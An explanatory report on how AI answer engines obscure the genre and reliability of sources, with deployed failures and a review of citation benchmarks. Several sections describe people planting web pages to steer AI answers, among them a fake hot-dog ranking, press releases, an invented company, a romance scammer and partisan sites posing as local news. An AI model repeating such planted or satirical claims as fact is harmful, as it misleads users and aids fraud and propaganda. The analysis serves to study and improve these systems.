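# How AI answer engines should convey the reliability and genre of their sources

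## What is the evidential status of a source, and how does a written answer hide it?

An answer engine takes a question in ordinary language, retrieves relevant documents and writes one answer from them, usually with links to some of the documents. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity, and chatbots with web search such as ChatGPT and Claude. For decades, search engines returned a ranked list of pages for the user to read, whereas answer engines also do the reading. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that AI Overviews alone has more than a billion users.

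The documents retrieved for a single question may include a ministry's report, a joke on a forum, an advertisement and one side of an academic dispute. The evidential status of a retrieved passage is its worth as evidence for a particular claim. It depends on the document's genre (news report, satire, opinion and so on), how often its source is right about such matters, how the statement reached the page, and whether informed people dispute it. People pick up much of this without trying when they read the document itself, but if they read only the answer, they learn only as much of it as the answer conveys.

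### From question to citation

Answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own produces text from patterns it learned in training. In RAG, software first fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes from them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the process from indexing and chunking through query formulation to the answer.

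Before anyone asks a question, a search company collects pages, stores them in searchable form (indexing) and, in many systems, cuts them into short passages (chunking). Chunking can put a notice at the top of a page, such as "our April Fools' edition", in a different passage from the joke it covers.

The model either searches or answers from memory. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, gave 1,000 requests for advice to two OpenAI models that could search. GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of them and GPT-5 for 20.0%. When a model searches, it turns the question into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this query fan-out. In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

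The next step is ranking, for which Google's AI features use the same systems as its ordinary search. Some systems also rank parts of pages. Perplexity, in text quoted by Jon Bratseth of the search-software company Vespa, describes treating "the individual sections and spans of documents" as units in their own right. A passage can therefore be selected because it fits the query, without the rest of the page, including whatever made the tone clear.

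The selected passages go into the model's context window, the text it can take into account as it writes, with little information about their sources. In Amazon's version, each result consists of a title, a source address and a snippet, according to AWS, its cloud division. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists an address, a title, the date of the last update and the content. In newer versions, Claude can also write and run code that filters the results before they reach the context window. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search within it. So the model usually has clues to what a source is, such as its domain or headline, but no field that states what kind of source it is.

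Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) formalizes this step. An answer consists of sentences l₁, …, lₖ, and each sentence lᵢ has a citation set Cᵢ ⊆ S, where S is the set of retrieved web sources. Each source is either in Cᵢ or not, so a systematic review and a stray remark on a forum count the same once they are cited.

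### What the list of links showed

Suppose a search for how to remove weeds without chemicals returns four pages: a fact sheet from an agricultural college that recommends pulling them by hand, a shop page selling horticultural vinegar, a forum post by someone who poured boiling water on the weeds and was pleased with the result, and a humour column in praise of goats. A list of links shows each page's site name and headline, next to results of other kinds. Most readers would take the shop's advice as a sales pitch, the forum post as one gardener's luck and the column as a joke.

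An answer engine might write, "To clear weeds without herbicides, pull them by hand, apply horticultural vinegar, pour boiling water over them or borrow a goat", with a citation number after each item. Each item comes from one of the cited pages, but the answer presents all four in the same voice.

Emily Bender makes the same point in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), using a medical query that returns links to a university medical center, WebMD, Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. A reader who sees the links can judge how well each source suits the question and, over the years, learn what each is good for. A single answer removes both opportunities, even when it is correct. Shah and Bender had already warned in *Situating Search* that proposals to generate information with language models threatened transparency and provenance. *Position* (2026) stresses that ranked lists showed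 readers competing viewpoints by default.

The old list of search results gave readers material for judging sources, but it did not ensure that they judged well. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, point to research showing that readers judged online sources unreliably long before language models. In *Understanding credibility judgements for web search snippets*, participants thought aloud as they assessed search results. They used ten categories of cue, and different people often read the same cue differently.

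The most direct measurement of how much of that material rewriting removes comes from Goyal and colleagues, who audited Reddit Answers, a feature that writes answers from discussions on Reddit. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that the system quoted, but only 0.06% of the answers it built from them. Selecting the comments had already reduced the amount of personal testimony. Goyal and colleagues call the result "evidentiary flattening", meaning that a statement based on one person's experience is written in the same voice as one that many commenters support. Answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to the same questions also contained far fewer first-person words than the Reddit comments. However, those two models almost never cited Reddit, so their figures reflect a general style of writing rather than changes to a particular source.

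The evidence that answers drop their sources' caution is weaker. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real search queries and found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search than in its answers without. They were 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. Both figures compare answers with what a model wrote from memory, rather than with the source pages, so they do not show that the summaries deleted doubts their sources had expressed. In the Reddit audit, which did compare answers with their sources, hedging rose by 17%.

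The quality of the prose does not help a reader guess how reliable the sources are either. Einarsson and colleagues had five experts review answers about the European Union from an Icelandic public service that ran on Google's Gemini models. Among the answers written from web search, fluency and relevance to the topic did not indicate whether the sources were sound.

### Four questions about a passage

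To judge how much weight a passage deserves, a reader needs to find out four separate things, any one of which can be a problem even when the other three are fine. The examples below are invented.

A source's evidential status depends partly on its genre. Suppose a local newspaper with an excellent record on council business runs an April Fools' item announcing parking permits for dogs, and an answer engine reports the scheme as real. The newspaper is reliable on the subject, the answer accurately repeats the page, and nobody has disputed the item because it is a joke. The error is presenting a joke as news, as Google's AI Overviews did when it repeated a satirical recommendation to eat a small rock every day.

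A sincere source can still be unreliable on a particular matter. For example, a gardening site might give last frost dates for a valley that its author copied from a table for another region, so most of them are off by weeks. The page is sincere factual writing, the answer repeats it faithfully, and no other source covers the question.

Citation support, which some papers call fidelity or groundedness, is whether the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. For example, a ferry company's timetable might list bicycles as free except in July and August, while the answer tells a family planning an August holiday that bicycles travel free. The timetable is an excellent source, but the answer leaves out the exception.

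A source's evidential status depends partly on whether other informed sources dispute it. For example, an answer might date a fortress to the ninth century and accurately cite a respected archaeologist, while two other equally respected excavators of the site argue for the eleventh. Checking the cited page won't reveal the dispute, because the evidence of it is in sources the answer leaves out.

Real citations also often fail on one property but not the others. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and used GPT-4o-mini to grade whether the page's purpose fitted the question, whether the type of source suited the subject, and whether the answer reflected the page. Only 0.42% of citations failed on all three, which is the share expected if the failures were independent. In 22.2% of citations, the only failure was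 that the answer didn't reflect the page, and in 19.8% it was the type of source. A test of any single property would therefore have passed many bad citations. The study did not test whether claims were disputed, so it doesn't cover the archaeologist's case.

### Reliability, credibility, suitability and provenance

Reliability is how often a source's factual statements on a given subject are right. A football magazine may be very reliable on transfer fees and worthless on knee surgery. In principle, anyone can measure reliability by checking a sample of the source's statements on that subject.

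Credibility is how believable people take a source to be. *Credibility And Search Engines* (Unkel and Haas, 2015) treats it as a subjective, perceived quality with two dimensions, expertise and trustworthiness, and notes that people generally perceive well-known news sites as more credible than others. Credibility can differ from reliability in either direction. People may believe a handsome website with a Latin name that is wrong most of the time, and doubt an ugly page of tables on a statistics office's server that is nearly always right. A system that estimates credibility has learned what persuades people, which is useful to know but is different from how often a source is right.

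Suitability depends on the type of source and the question. A personal blog may be suitable for a recipe but not for a drug dose. Seo and colleagues score each combination of ten subject areas and six types of publication from 1 to 5. Panels of specialists rated the combinations independently to check the scores. The approach is practical because a system can often tell a blog from an official site without knowing anything else about them. It is also coarse, because a kidney specialist's careful blog gets the same score as every other medical blog. A reliable page can therefore count as unsuitable.

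Provenance is the chain from a statement's first publication, through its copies, to the page the system retrieved. Suppose a mattress company issues a press release about back pain, and five lifestyle sites rewrite it. An answer that cites all five appears to have five independent sources, but it has only one, a company with a commercial interest in the claim. The number of links doesn't show whether a claim is corroborated, because corroboration requires sources with separate origins.

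### Why a numbered citation answers none of the four

A citation in an encyclopedia or a journal reflects a person's judgement. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, describes a human editor's citation as an act of deference, in which the editor invokes an outside authority to support a claim. Readers have had good reason to take a citation as a sign that someone thought the source reliable enough to cite.

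The citation number in an answer engine mostly just points to an address. xAI's documentation for its Grok models defines it as a sequential display number attached to a URL. OpenAI's citation record holds the source's address, its title and a location, and Anthropic's adds up to 150 characters of the cited text. Google Cloud's citation format for developers, *GroundingMetadata*, holds an address, a title and a domain, and links them to a passage of the answer. Google calls each such item "a piece of evidence" and says developers can use the domain to filter out low-quality sources, but developers have to work out which sources those are. The format also has a field for a confidence score, but that score was about whether the reference supports the claim, and the field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models. None of these records has a field for genre, reliability or dispute.

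A citation comes closest to settling the third of the four questions, since it implies that the page supports the sentence. But *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that a link can be present without supporting the statement beside it, which is why citation benchmarks check individual sentences or claims. Even perfect support would leave the other three questions open. Einarsson and colleagues note that a system that cites flawlessly still needs trustworthy sources.

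A reader can follow the link to check the source, and companies have begun to restore some of the lost cues around links. In May 2026, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google would show a site's name or page title when a desktop user hovers over a link, and would add community names to links to discussions. These labels help readers who already know the site recognize the source's genre.

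### What a system can do about a doubtful source

The simplest option is to leave the source out. Google wrote in 2025 that it had made changes to keep satirical content out of AI Overviews. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to up to 100 domains or block up to 100, and its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Exclusion works for the goat example but less well for the patients' forum because, as Bender pointed out, a person with the illness may value that forum more than anything else on the list.

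A system can also keep the source but give it less weight. For example, it might base its recommendation on the college's fact sheet and take only a price from the vinegar shop. The reader can't see this weighting and has to trust it.

In-text attribution describes the source within the sentence, as in "one gardener on a forum reports that boiling water worked". It adds a few words but restores the cue that Reddit Answers removes. It is also the natural way to report the fortress's dates, with each attributed to its excavator. A label instead puts a mark such as "forum post", "satire" or "advertisement" beside the link. This leaves the prose unchanged, but it helps only readers who look at the label, and someone has to decide which label each page gets.

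None of these options would have helped the family with the bicycles. Their source was official, reliable and undisputed, and the only remedy was to check the sentence against the timetable before showing it to them.

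## What has gone wrong in deployed answer engines?

In May 2024, shortly after Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people posted screenshots of answers that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Similar errors have surfaced every year since, and by autumn 2026 some involved fraud and elections. In most of these cases the answer matched a real web page but gave no sign that the page was a joke, fiction or self-promotion. Sometimes another site had copied the text without that information, sometimes the answer engine missed it on an openly comic page, and sometimes the page's author had hidden it from the start.

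### Jokes that lost their context in copying

The advice about rocks began as an article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. ResFrac, a maker of geological software, had a copy on its website. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported that when users asked how many rocks they should eat, the AI Overview cited ResFrac, credited geologists at Berkeley and recommended "at least one small rock per day". It also passed on a fictional doctor's suggestion to hide rocks in ice cream or peanut butter.

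On The Onion's own site, most readers can tell from the name at the top of the page that the article is a joke. ResFrac's site lacked that clue, and its address was misleading because a geological software company sounds like a good source on rocks. The same error also appeared without a language model rewriting the text. A technology journalist whose post The Journal reproduced had seen the same advice in Google's featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that Google was already showing above its search results.

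Copying also explains the case of the Cwmbran roundabouts. In 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town, published an April Fools' story claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger national news site had taken it without permission, and he could not get it removed. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* reports that on 1 April 2025 Black looked up his old hoaxes and found Google's AI presenting this one as real. Directly below the answer was an article from a learner-driver website that made the same claim and would have seemed to confirm it.

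According to the BBC, the answer engine did hedge, writing that Cwmbran "reportedly" had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. Readers can tell from "reportedly" that someone else made the claim, but not who made it or whether they meant it.

The glue suggestion came from a Reddit thread about ten years old, in which a user with an obscene screen name advised mixing an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue into the pizza sauce. The advice itself reads like any other cooking tip. The clues that it was a joke were the screen name and the setting, and the answer included neither.

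*The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) relays a finding by The Verge that Google was again suggesting glue, this time citing a more reputable source, a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The article had repeated the advice to report that it was wrong, but Google's answer gave the advice without saying it was wrong. By the time Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared.

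### Jokes on openly comic sites

Copying can't explain the other satire cases, in which the answer engine cited the satirical site directly. The Needling calls itself "Seattle's Only Real Fake News". In 2022 it ran a story in which geologists promised that Mount Rainier would not erupt during the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". The joke is that the eruption would kill the reader. In 2024 the story appeared in AI Overviews for searches about an eruption and stayed there for a few days, The Needling's founder told GeekWire, a technology news site. On Facebook, Meta's AI mistook a Needling article for a real report when it summarized readers' comments, describing some as humorous and others as "skeptical about the report's claims".

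A year later the same thing happened to The Beaverton, a Canadian parody site. Its 2024 article announced that Cape Breton, an island in Nova Scotia, would create a "new, more annoying time zone". In June 2025 the article's writer, Janel Comeau, posted screenshots of Google and Meta repeating the claim, according to Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025). Google's answer put the island 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. Meta's answer gave the islanders' feeling of being ignored as the reason for the change, paraphrasing a quotation the article had invented for a local mayor.

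The numbers in the article are consistent, since Newfoundland is 30 minutes ahead of the mainland. A system that checked the article only for internal contradictions would have found none in them. The clues that it was a joke were the publisher's name and the word "annoying", which no government would put in an announcement.

Fiction that imitates official documents is even harder for answer engines. The SCP Foundation is a collection of horror stories by fans, written as case files on dangerous objects. Futurism, a technology news site, found at least 20 cases in which AI Overviews described these objects as real, according to a summary in AInauten's *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*. One story, about a toaster, is written in the first person as a gimmick. The AI Overview also used the first person and presented the toaster's fictional victims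 as real people.

### Google's explanation and its fixes

Google gave its account of the first wave of errors in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, at the end of May 2024. It argued that AI Overviews rarely make things up because they show only information that top web results support. When they are wrong, Google said, the system has usually misread the question, missed a nuance in the wording of a page, or found little good information.

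Google attributed the rock answer partly to a data void, a subject on which few good pages exist. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discuss it, so the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that did. Google blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content" in forums, but said that forums often provide authentic first-hand information.

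This account is plausible, and later research supports part of it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But the account also exposes a weakness in Google's safeguard, because a top web result did support the rock answer, even though that result was a joke.

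Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. For example, it said it would get better at detecting nonsensical questions and show no AI Overview for them, include less satire and humour, and use fewer forum posts and other user-generated content where they might give misleading advice. It also restricted AI Overviews for questions where they had proved less helpful. Roytburg reports that BrightEdge, a marketing company, found that the share of search results with AI Overviews fell from 84% to 15%, though Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's searches were not representative.

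The two cases from 2025 came about a year after these changes, and each got past them in a different way. "Does Cape Breton have its own time zone" is a sensible question, so a filter for nonsense would not be expected to block it. It wasn't much of a data void either. When Daily Hive repeated the search on 11 June, two days after Comeau's post, the AI answer had gone, the first result was timeanddate.com, an ordinary reference site, and The Beaverton's article came second. The limit on satire should have caught this case, because The Beaverton is openly satirical.

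The Cwmbran story would have been much harder to catch. A list of satirical publishers would not include a local news site that publishes one joke story a year, let alone the national site and the driving site that repeated it. The data void explanation fits well, because few people have written seriously about roundabouts per square kilometre. A system would have needed to trace the claim to Black's page and read the note there to recognise the joke.

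The changes may have stopped many other jokes that nobody heard about, so these two cases don't show that they failed overall. But the changes were clearly incomplete, and outsiders can't easily tell how general they were. Google wrote that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but the Journal reported that the company was manually disabling AI Overviews for individual queries that had gone wrong. Both The Needling's story and the Cape Breton answer vanished within days of appearing or attracting attention. The disappearance of one bad answer is therefore weak evidence that the underlying problem has been fixed.

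### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

People post screenshots of absurd answers and almost never of ordinary ones, so the screenshots can't show how often answer engines make mistakes. If an AI Overview had left out The Beaverton and correctly put Cape Breton on Atlantic time, nobody would have written about it. Some of the evidence from 2024 was also false. Google said people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, including some of supposed advice on smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Google also said it had seen new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

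Google said that fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had led to a violation of its content policies. Those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so the figure does not measure how often AI Overviews were wrong.

The anecdotes may also understate the problem, because believable errors are the least likely to be reported in the news. The rocks and glue answers spread because anyone could see they were wrong. Black noticed the roundabouts error only because he had invented the story, and he pointed out that someone in Scotland searching for roads in Wales might come across it without knowing it was made up. Audits that put a fixed set of questions to several systems can measure error rates, but only for the kind of question they include.

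### Planted and invented pages

*Google's AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* describes how an AI Overview presented a fictional theory as real. Eduardo Valdés-Hevia, an artist who works mostly in horror, had written the theory for a creative project and fooled Google by accident, but other people have done so deliberately.

In 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a ranking on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The ranking was based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, Germain said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini's text was almost identical to Germain's and that Anthropic's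 Claude did not repeat the claim.

The page praising Germain was original and appeared on his own website, so, as he pointed out, a reader who saw its address might have suspected bias. He also found commercial examples. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI answers to describe its products as "free from side effects", and answers about hair transplant clinics and gold investments came straight from press releases.

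The companies' later answers about the hot-dog claim were better. When Gizmodo asked, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a list of hypothetical champions, but when pressed for real information it traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page, the source that its first answer had omitted. Germain had also invented a claim about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, an AI Overview praised a fictional sergeant in Portland.

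Debunking may have helped the hot-dog story survive. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with a rival page and failed. Germain guesses that his claim had an advantage because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the article explained that it was untrue. The glue advice had come back through a news report in much the same way.

In July 2026, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on the supposed website of a little-known Texas company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The company exists as a legal entity, but the site described a multinational with more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs. Reporters could find no trace of its executives, and searches for its Texas phone numbers turned up a baklava caterer, a taxi firm and a doctor's office. The site's registration led to a service that builds websites with AI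 for $2.99 a month. The hosting company took the site down after ProPublica asked about it, and nobody knows why someone built it.

Google's AI Overview had described the company as genuine. When a reporter searched for an award claimed on the company's supposed website, the AI Overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients". The claim came from that website, but the answer looked like confirmation from a second source. Google again replied that there might not be high-quality information for such uncommon searches. That will nearly always be true for an invented business, because only its inventor has any reason to write about it.

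A criminal case from August 2026 shows what such false confirmation can do. US prosecutors charged a man and an alleged accomplice with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. They say he met most of the women on dating apps and posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a wealthy investor. The FBI arrested both men on 24 August, according to Field Level Media's *Feds say fake 49ers player swindled $1.3M from women* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

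A man tricked women by posing as a 49ers player. Some of them grew suspicious and looked him up. A court document says that search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player, because of his false posts on social media. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that he had shared a screenshot of one such AI Overview on Instagram, which made his own claim seem to come from Google.

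The AI answers were probably a small part of the alleged scheme, which began in February 2022, more than two years before AI Overviews launched. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) describes staged photographs, a filmed contract signing and phone apps that displayed fake bank balances. But the women who searched were following the usual advice for such a situation, and for some of them the search made things worse.

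### Propaganda and imitation newspapers

Researchers who study foreign influence campaigns fear that governments could plant falsehoods on a much larger scale. One concern is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and several search engines on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them. The chatbots mostly rejected the stories, but the AI summaries in search engines did worse. The test covered falsehoods from many outlets, so it doesn't isolate the influence of Pravda's sites.

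In-text attribution can name the wrong source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report. The claim came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. The answer named a source, as a careful answer should, but it repeated the video's false attribution to the magazine. It did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

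ChatGPT did much better with a petition that supposedly called for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It pointed out that the reported signature counts seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or they may be more common on subjects where good reporting is scarce.

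Propagandists benefit from posing as local newspapers because readers tend to trust them and few people outside the area know which titles are real. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network of 167 sites posing as local news outlets. NewsGuard noted that the chatbots should have had information about the network, which had been on the front page of the New York Times the month before.

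In September 2026, during the US midterm campaign, NewsGuard reported that nearly half of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

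A month later, NPR found a similar problem. In 19 answers, about half of those in its test, ChatGPT cited sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), all 16 stories on that site were about him. NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites, and several groups it contacted denied involvement or didn't respond.

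The stories can mislead without containing any false statements. A site that covers only one candidate will offer more detail about that candidate's plans than about anyone else's, and an answer that ranks candidates by published detail will favour whoever has such a site. The problem is one of genre, because campaign material was passing as news. The Beacon labelled its pages as news articles in their source code, so a system that relied on publishers' labels would have classified them wrongly. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, although both companies had access to them.

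## What do attribution benchmarks measure?

Researchers use attribution benchmarks to measure how often answer engines go wrong. They score answers to a large set of questions, usually on whether the cited sources support them. An answer that accurately repeats its source gets the same score whether that source is a national statistics office or a parody site, yet news reports often quote the results as error rates.

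### The "according to" test

Many of these benchmarks build on a definition by Google researchers. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "according to this source" in front. In their example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the paragraph, which never mentions his age, because a reader can work it out from the two dates.

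Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their definition. They do not judge whether a statement is true, and write that doing so would require measuring source quality separately, alongside AIS.

Two papers from 2023 turned this yes-or-no test into scores for whole answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four answer engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people check the answers against the cited pages. They defined two measures. Citation recall shows how much of the answer has support:

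citation recall = statements that their own citations fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

Nearly every sentence needs one, even "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions are remarks by the system about itself and questions to the user. Citation precision shows how many of the citations are any use:

citation precision = (F + J) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. J is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. An answer engine that adds many unnecessary citations to every sentence can have high recall but very low precision.

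On average across the four systems, 51.5% of sentences had full support from their own citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision).

The annotators needed about four minutes per answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the work with an entailment model, which takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second. In their benchmark, ALCE, φ(text, s) is 1 if the text implies sentence s and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence with a set of citations C has a recall of 1 if C isn't empty and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the cited passages joined together. For precision, ALCE looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if

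φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation doesn't count if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. All other citations count, as long as the sentence has a recall of 1.

Researchers still use these measures or close variants. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) takes its claim-level precision and recall from ALCE. In October 2026, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* scored long reports partly by the percentage of citations that support their claims.

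### A worked example

In an invented example, someone asks about visiting a lighthouse and gets a four-sentence answer that cites five pages, A to E.

| Sentence, with its citations | What the cited pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse dates from 1871 and is 38 metres tall (A, B). | A gives the year and B the height. | Yes, together | A, B |
| It is open every day in July (C, D). | C lists daily opening from June to August. D is about seabirds. | Yes, from C | C |
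| Adults pay £6 and under-fives go free (E). | E gives £8 for adults and free entry for under-fives. | No | None |
| The tower has no lift (no citation). | – | No | – |

Citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the five citations, C supports its sentence alone (F = 1) and A and B support theirs together (J = 2), so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Page E confirms the part about under-fives but doesn't count as support, because the sentence as a whole is wrong. ALCE's rule gives the same result. Under that rule, D is irrelevant because C is enough without it, but A counts because removing it would leave the year unsupported.

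The score also depends on the unit. The four sentences contain six claims, and their citations support four of them, for a score of 67%. If page C also mentioned the lack of a lift, a test that checked every claim against all five pages together would accept the last sentence too and report 83%. If the unit were the whole answer, the answer would fail because it gets the price wrong.

For simplicity, Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, because linguists have no clear definition of a single claim. But scoring by sentence can give odd results. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case in which one page supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE marks the second citation as redundant, though it is reasonable to include it. Other choices of definition can affect scores even more. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that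 the same GPT-3.5 answers had a precision of 39.5% by ALCE's definition and 72.3% by its own.

### Why a joke gets full marks

Suppose an answer engine writes, "The council is introducing parking permits for dogs", and cites the local newspaper's April Fools' item announcing them. The answer scores 100% on both recall and precision, because the item supports the claim. The advice to eat a small rock every day would have scored the same.

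An answer that identifies a joke could even score worse than one that reports it as fact. ALCE divides its sources into 100-word passages. The sentence "The newspaper joked that the council would introduce parking permits for dogs" would have a recall of zero if the words "April Fools" were in a different passage from the one cited, because the cited passage would not support "joked".

Both formulas also leave out how reliable a source is, so an answer that accurately copies a gardening site's wrong frost dates gets a perfect score.

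Copying a source can earn almost perfect citation scores, as Gao and colleagues found when they returned the top search result word for word as the answer and cited it. ALCE guards against this by scoring fluency and correctness separately from citations, using reference answers to judge correctness. A reference answer could expose the problem in the dog permit example, but most questions people ask an answer engine don't come with one.

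Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in products. Of the four systems they tested, Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, 89.5%, and the lowest helpfulness ratings. When they asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited.

Benchmarks should still check whether a cited page supports a claim, because the page's quality is irrelevant if the claim isn't there. But they also need to assess the source itself, as the audit by Seo and colleagues does by grading page purpose and source type.

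### How good are the automatic judges?

Gao and colleagues found that their entailment model matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Its main weakness was that it couldn't recognise partial support.

Many newer benchmarks use a general language model as the judge, so the results depend on the judge's instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses one prompt to ask the judge whether an uncited sentence needs a citation. If it does, the sentence scores zero for recall. Under the precision prompt, a citation counts if the page supports "some key points" of the statement. This standard is lower than Liu and colleagues'. Page E would meet it because the page is right about under-fives, so the lighthouse answer's precision would rise from 60% to 80%.

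Judges also disagree with people by varying amounts. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, had people repeat 100 of their GPT-5 judge's checks and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had their judge identify both whether a sentence contained an error and what type it was, and the judge matched the human verdict on 76% of sentences. Corrected for chance, its agreement with people was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, not far below the 0.71 between human annotators.

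Judge error matters more when two systems score within a few points of each other than when one scores far above the other. It also matters a lot when failures are rare, because even a small share of wrong verdicts can then change the measured failure rate substantially.

### Finding the source of a quotation

One of the best-known results comes from a different kind of test, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave each of eight AI search tools a quoted passage and asked for its source, and many of the wrong answers were confident, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025). FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025) reports that more than 60% of all answers were incorrect, and 37% of Perplexity's.

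This test measures whether a tool can trace a text to its publisher, which is closer to provenance than to citation support. It doesn't follow that 60% of the citations in ordinary answers were wrong. Someone who asks about mortgage rates, for example, needs a page that supports the answer, and several pages might support it.

### Tests of products in 2025 and 2026

DeepTRACE, the audit by Venkit and colleagues, goes further than recall and precision by comparing two grids. Both have a row for each statement in an answer and a column for each source the answer lists. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in the first grid that are also marked as support in the second. A statement that none of the listed sources support counts as unsupported, even if it has citations.

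In August 2025 they ran 303 questions through nine public systems, including deep-research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. In GPT-5's deep-research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and citation accuracy was 79.1%. In its ordinary web search, 58.9% of relevant statements had no support, and citation accuracy was 31.4%. Perplexity's deep-research agent had the highest share of unsupported relevant statements, at 97.5%.

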